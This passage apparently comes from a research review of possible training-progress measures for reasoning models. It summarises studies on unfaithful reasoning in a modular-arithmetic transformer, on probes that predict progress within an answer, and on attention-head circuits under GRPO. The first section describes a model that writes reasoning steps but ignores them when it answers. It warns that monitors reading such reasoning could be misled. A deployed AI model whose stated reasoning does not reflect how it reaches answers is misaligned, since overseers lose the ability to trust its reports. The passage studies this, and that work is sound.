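A model may write correct steps and still ignore them when it answers. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, measured this in a small transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97 from chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

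The first expression is the problem, the second is a reasoning step, and the last number is the answer. The transformer learned by ordinary next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. The researchers deliberately added errors to the training data. In the main run, they replaced a number in the problem with a random one in 1% of examples, and did the same to the first number of the reasoning step in 10%.

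If the reasoning step is 50 − 19 instead of 18 − 19, a model that relies on the written step will answer 31, while one that works directly from the problem will still answer 96. At checkpoints throughout training, Wang, Alazali and Zhong measured how far the model's predictions were from each of these two rules, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a rule that allows only one answer, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90%, and 4.6 if the model gives all 97 numbers equal probability. When the problem and the step disagreed, the researchers also measured how far the predictions were from a uniform guess.

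These scores, together with a check of the format, separated four phases:

| Phase | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learns where the symbols go |
| 1 | Calculates the answer from the written step |
| 2 | Guesses almost uniformly if the problem and the step disagree |
| 3 | Calculates the answer from the problem and ignores the step |

The last method gives the most accurate answers on this data because the problem contains fewer errors than the step. But it requires two operations at once, which is probably why the model learned it last. During phase 2, the model became less certain of its answers on average even though its training loss kept falling.

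The phases depended on the error rates in the data. When the problem and the step both had 10% errors, the model stayed in phase 2. When the problem had 10% errors and the step had 1%, the model kept relying on the step. These results are causal evidence about what drives the phases. However, the divergence scores gave no early warning, since most of the sharp drops in loss came at the transitions. The phase boundaries also varied with the random seed.

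Wang, Alazali and Zhong leave reinforcement learning to future work. If reasoning models can reach something like phase 3, a measure based on their written reasoning could keep improving after the reasoning has stopped affecting their answers. This might have happened in the models Singh and colleagues studied that did as well without reasoning as with it. Testing this would require changing the models' written steps and checking whether their answers also changed.

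### Progress through a single answer

"Progress" sometimes means how far a model is through the answer it is writing. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) defines it as k/(k + r), where k is the number of reasoning tokens written so far and r is the number still to come.

Researchers divided each reasoning text into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict from a token's activations which part it came from. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, but its accuracy fell to 21% on texts longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers also trained models to print estimates of their progress as they worked. On mathematics problems, the best model's estimates were off by 16 percentage points on average. Always printing 50% would be off by about 25 points if the estimates were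 evenly spaced through the text.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the probes may partly detect a token's position and the usual length of a text rather than progress towards a solution. Progress through an answer also can't replace a measure of progress over training, because a model can be 90% of the way through a wrong answer at any point in its training.

### Attention heads during reinforcement learning

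A limited search found no 2026 study that follows a planning circuit through reinforcement learning. The closest match is *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of mathematics problems by Park, Jeong and Kang (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and mapped its circuits every 100 steps. For each map, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components affected its output and kept the strongest. They then listed the attention heads that were in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

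When the model learned from worked solutions, many new attention heads appeared, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed. Under reinforcement learning, fewer heads appeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

The number of heads in the circuit changes at the same time as the reward, so it gives no early signal. It may also exaggerate how much the circuit changes, because a head is included when its connections rank among the strongest, and a small change in its influence could add it or remove it.

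The interventions gave mixed results. Park and colleagues changed the strength, in the original model, of the heads that had appeared after 100 steps of training on school mathematics. Making them 1.3 times as strong raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to 60, and halving their strength raised it to 63. Since both changes improved the score, it is hard to see how the heads could simply be helping or harming performance. Halving their strength also lowered the AIME24 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems.

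### The candidates compared

The table shows which of the three requirements for a progress measure each candidate meets. It includes the two planning studies from the previous section, on the Sokoban agent and the Countdown model.

| Measure | Smoother than the visible score | Moves earlier | Causal evidence | Planning task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases passed (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but levels off long before the jump | Training on it led to a jump for one type of puzzle but not another | Borderline: programs that solve puzzles |
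| Length of reasoning (Singh and colleagues) | Unclear; rises, then falls | Unclear | None | No |
| Correctness of reasoning (Singh and colleagues) | Unclear | Not shown; falls as accuracy rises | None | No |
| Variety of planning phrases (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | Not shown | Not shown; rises with accuracy | Suggestive | No: mathematics |
| Divergence scores (Wang, Alazali and Zhong) | No | No | Errors in the data change the phases | No: arithmetic |
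| Number of new attention heads (Park and colleagues) | No | No | Mixed | No: mathematics |
| Position within an answer (Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues) | Not tracked over training | Not tracked over training | None | No: mostly mathematics |
| Probes for plans in Sokoban | Not shown | Not shown | Only in the finished agent | Yes |
| Attention heads that check answers in Countdown | Measured only before and after training | Measured only before and after training | Only before and after training | Yes |

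Of these measures, only the share of test cases passed comes from runs with a documented plateau and jump in reward. For most of the others, there has hardly been a fair test of whether they move before a jump, because the researchers did not report one. Manufactoria would be a good place to run that test, since Sun and colleagues already know several ways to make the jump come sooner.
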